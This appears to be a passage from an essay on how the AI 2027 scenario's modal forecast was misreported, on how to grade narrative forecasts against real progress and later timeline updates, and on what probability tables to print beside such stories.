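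The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* supports the complaint. The article correctly describes 2027 as the year the authors had thought most likely, and it quotes Kokotajlo's remark that their timelines were already longer than that at publication. But it then reports that the new model predicts autonomous coding in the 2030s "rather than 2027", and superintelligence in 2034, after a delay of about three years. This is inconsistent, since 2034 is seven years after 2027. Kokotajlo had given a date of "around 2030" on X, which would be a three-year delay, so the article seems to have combined his date with one from Lifland's settings.

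The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated how far, as comparing medians with medians shows. The project uses a bare year to mean the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI therefore moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half.

The same comparison can suggest a delay when the forecast hasn't changed. In the two-variable example, the modal date for superintelligence is year 3.4, while the median-parameter run reaches it in year 6. A journalist who compared the two would report a delay of 2.6 years.

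The headlines were less accurate than the articles. Inc's began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the story that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) presented a new model by several people as one man changing his mind.

### Attempts to prevent the misreading

The authors had warned readers in the scenario's first footnote. One early reader thought this wasn't enough, and predicted that people would look back on the story and find it too fast because some unlikely event would cause a delay that the story had left out. Lifland conceded that the authors could perhaps have signalled this more strongly. But he thought the footnote was already fairly prominent, and he worried that heavier caveats would damage the authors' credibility with people who aren't used to them.

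Others objected that the project seemed to expect AI sooner than it really did. The chart it shared most came from a model that predicted earlier dates than Lifland's own forecast, because the team hadn't had time to make a similar chart of the all-things-considered forecasts. Lifland accepted that this may have been a mistake.

Neither answer deals with the title, which readers see even if they skip the footnote, and which gives a year without its probability. The authors' reasons for keeping 2027 explain why the events stayed in that year, but not why the year had to be in the title. They could have left the date out of the title without rewriting anything, though the story would have been easier to forget.

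On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction. They begin by admitting that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, and they link to an explanation of right-skewed histograms and to their latest forecasts. The newspaper articles appeared within two months and still made the mistake. One reason may be that the note describes the old medians only as "somewhat longer". Even a journalist who understood that 2027 was a mode had no old median in the text to compare with the new one. The AI Futures Project later admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

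Switching the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs fixed the confusion about whose dates they were, but risked creating the opposite confusion about Lifland. A commenter on the clarification suggested a standard vocabulary for probabilities, like the one intelligence analysts use. That might stop people from reading "could" as "will". It wouldn't have helped the Independent, which correctly wrote "most likely" but got the comparison wrong.

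Sympathetic readers got confused too. One wrote that the authors had repeatedly stressed that the scenario was faster than their mode. Lifland explained that it was faster than their *median*.

### Experiments with single and multiple forecasts

Hurricane forecast maps have the same problem. The standard American map shows the most likely track as a line inside a cone of uncertainty. The line for Hurricane Charley pointed toward Tampa, and the storm came ashore well to the south. The landfall was inside the cone, but it surprised many people who had been watching the line, according to *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007).

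In *Effects of Track and Threat Information on Judgments of Hurricane Strike Probability* (2014), Wu, Lindell and colleagues asked 162 students to judge how likely hypothetical hurricanes were to strike each of eight sectors around the Gulf of Mexico. The students saw a track, a cone, or both. They gave the highest probability to the sector the storm was heading for, but still gave the others some chance, and their answers followed about the same pattern with all three displays. So a single line doesn't necessarily make people certain. This may not hold for AI takeoffs, because most people know that hurricanes can turn, and nobody has comparable experience with takeoffs.

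*Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the hurricane forecast cone with a map of many possible tracks. People tended to misread the widening cone as a growing storm. They understood the spread better with the many-track map, but when they judged the danger to one particular place, they could give too much weight to a single track that passed through it. Someone who reads five short takeoff stories might likewise give too much weight to the one set in their own country.

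The most relevant finding for takeoff models comes from *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015). The study compared hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations where each frame shows one random draw, with error bars and with violin plots, which draw the shape of a distribution. People were much more accurate with the animations when a question involved two or three quantities, such as how often one would be larger than another. For a single quantity, all three displays worked about equally well on most questions.

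That suggests a printed range is enough if a writer only wants to convey the date of coding automation. To show that early dates tend to come with short takeoffs, a writer would do better to present several runs one after another. This is an extrapolation, since none of these researchers tested long stories, and readers may find a vivid story harder to discount than a line on a map.

### Why grading a story differs from scoring a forecast

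A grader checks whether real events follow the story's order and how quickly they happen. The pace is the time the story allowed for a change divided by the time the change actually took. For example, the leading company in AI 2027 reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October 2025, six months after publication, so the real pace was about a third of the story's.

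A pace doesn't show whether the forecaster's probabilities were good. Suppose two people publish the same story, in which coding automation arrives in year 3. The first holds the probabilities from the two-variable example, with 17% on year 3 and the rest spread widely. The second puts 70% on year 3 and 5% on each of years 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and "later". If coding automation arrives in year 5, the two stories get the same grade.

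A forecast's Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability it gave each outcome and what happened, counted as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

| Coding automation arrives in | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Year 5 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Average over the example's ensemble | 0.81 | 1.18 |

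If the example's probabilities are right, the first forecaster scores better on average. But the second scores much better if coding automation arrives in year 3, which has a 17% chance. There will be only one actual date for coding automation, so it can't show which forecaster had the better probabilities. Comparing them takes many outcomes, which in practice means scoring many smaller predictions along the way.

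Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which people forecast a range of AI measures for 2025. Such surveys also show whether other forecasters made the same mistake as a story. In AI 2027, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The survey's respondents also predicted too high a score, 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%, although they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The story's error on SWE-bench therefore isn't good evidence that the story was based on an unusually fast run.

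### The grades AI 2027 has received

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compare real events with the detailed story they wrote earlier. They check whether events are roughly following the story, estimate the pace of events relative to it, and stretch or shrink the timeline for the rest of their forecast to match.

In February 2026, the forecasters estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. In the story, coding is automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and adjusting for this with the AI Futures Model moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

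The headline figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged them by category, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because it is less certain about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce than about how much compute there will be. That reason is sensible, but another grader could also have correctly reported 84% for the same year.

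The grade also depends on which run counts as the prediction. The coding time horizon that METR measured at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run among those that reach the Superhuman Coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve published with the story. Both curves end on the same date, yet the same measurements look on schedule against the first and a third too slow against the second.

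At least one reader had already judged the AI 2027 model by the mistaken curve, which showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, the forum user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, called this strong evidence against the model. Lifland replied that it was fair to judge the group by a curve it had labelled a simplified version of its model, but that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the central run from the model itself.

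A revised starting point can also lower a grade. Uplift, or how much AI speeds up software research, was well behind the pace AI 2027 predicted. After publication, METR ran an experiment in which programmers were slower with AI tools, and the AI 2027 authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year. If uplift really rose from 1.1 to 1.3, it grew by as much as predicted, but a grader who uses the story's baseline will record no progress. The AI Futures Project similarly said that this part of the grading was arguably too harsh. A critic worried instead that the 65% relied too much on benchmarks and datacenters, when uplift was at only 17% of what the authors had predicted.

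The grades for events are more favourable and less precise. The prediction of agents that book trips but struggle to attract users matched mid-2025 well, and coding agents did begin to change programmers' work. The AI Futures Project gave itself little credit for describing how companies train models to follow a written specification, since they already did so at publication. It estimated the top company's real lead at zero to two months, much shorter than OpenBrain's. A commenter asked how it could grade the lead without saying which company was ahead.

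*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, is more generous. It puts reality about one month behind the story, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. The story was only five months old at the end of August, so reality took six months to cover five months of the story, which is 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for two years after publication would arrive almost five months late.

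By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70–90%. Not all of the rise came from faster progress, because the August grading left out some compute predictions and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where AI had done badly. The authors thought their early-2026 chapter on coding automation had been very accurate, but they graded the mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government consolidates its AI projects, as more of a miss.

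A story that runs somewhat too fast may still be more accurate than the alternatives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

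### The November 2026 update

The forecasts had been moving earlier for most of 2026. The August update gave these all-things-considered dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

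METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and computing records, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speedup from these figures. (If speedups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In AI 2027, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. Nine months earlier, uplift had been one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind the story. Uplift covers software research, while the 1.7 covers progress as a whole. Even so, a story can go from too fast to too slow on similar measures within a year.

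The estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The same calculation would then give an AI-driven speedup of only about 1.3, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR couldn't publish it.

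Despite this uncertainty, METR's report was the main evidence that persuaded all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts, including the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

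The model's date of February 2027 for the SAR comes from runs that match only the November speedup. If the runs must also have a speedup of just 1.2 in May, the date is later, because many of the runs that match November alone were accelerating even more sharply. A run meant to start from the present should therefore match the recent trend as well as the current level.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility, a warning that applies well to a scenario with 2027 in its title. He argues that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives that soon.

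### What a match would show

If the SAR arrives in 2027, many people will conclude that the authors chose the right run. Its arrival would be good evidence that their forecasts were better than much slower ones. In the two-variable example, coding automation has a 17% chance of arriving in year 3. A slower forecast, with a median of 8 years and the same spread on a log scale, would give it about a 7% chance. Arrival in year 3 would therefore favour the faster forecast by about 2.4 to 1, and someone who had trusted the two equally should then be about 71% confident in the faster one.

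But a match wouldn't show that the mode is a better choice than the median, because both can come from the same distribution. Suppose one writer uses the mode and sets coding automation in the middle of the third year, at 2.5, while another uses the median of 4. The median story has the closer date in about 60% of the runs. If coding automation arrives in the third year, the modal story will have the closer date, but the median would still have been the better choice for a writer who wanted the smaller error.

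A matching date also would not confirm the rest of the plot, so the other parts need separate grades. AI 2027's race depends on one company having a long lead and on China stealing its model, but an SAR could arrive on schedule without either. The takeoff that follows could also be much slower than in the story.

A missed date would be just as hard to interpret if companies or governments slowed AI development, since a pause in early 2027 would leave the forecast untested. The authors would be delighted if a slowdown made them miss the date.

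### What to print beside the story

The newspapers' mistake shows that a label such as "our modal year" isn't enough. Readers also need numbers that let them compare the story with the rest of the ensemble and with later forecasts.

Suppose a writer using the two-variable example tells the story of a run with coding automation at 2.5 years and a takeoff of 1.4 years. A note before the first chapter could read:

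> This is a typical run from the 17% of runs in which AI automates coding in the third year. In about 10% of all runs, AI automates coding that year and takeoff lasts between half and twice as long as it does here. The probabilities come from one forecaster's inputs on the date shown and assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The note has to define resemblance, because the share of runs that resemble the story depends on the definition. If a run only had to come within a factor of two of the story on both the coding date and the takeoff duration, about 31% would qualify instead of 10%. A writer could choose the definition that gives the better-sounding percentage, so the definition should be in the same sentence as the percentage.

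Below the note, a small table can give the main dates:

| | This story | Median | Middle 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until coding automation | 2.5 | 4 | 1.4 to 11 |
| Takeoff duration in years | 1.4 | 2 | 0.6 to 7.2 |
| Years until superintelligence | 3.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 to 18 |

This table shows that the story is faster than the median but well within the range. It would also help to give the chance of coding automation by a fixed date, which is 36% by the end of the third year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave very different forecasts when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at a given probability. If experts' answers change that much with the wording, readers probably benefit from seeing both forms.

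The table can't show which dates and takeoffs occur in the same run, so the writer should also describe a few other runs in a sentence or two each. These should be drawn at random from the ensemble so that readers don't have to wonder why the writer picked them. The writer should also label the curve in every chart as a run, a median or an illustration.

When the forecast changes, the writer should leave the original table in place and add a dated one below it. A journalist can then compare the old median with the new one.
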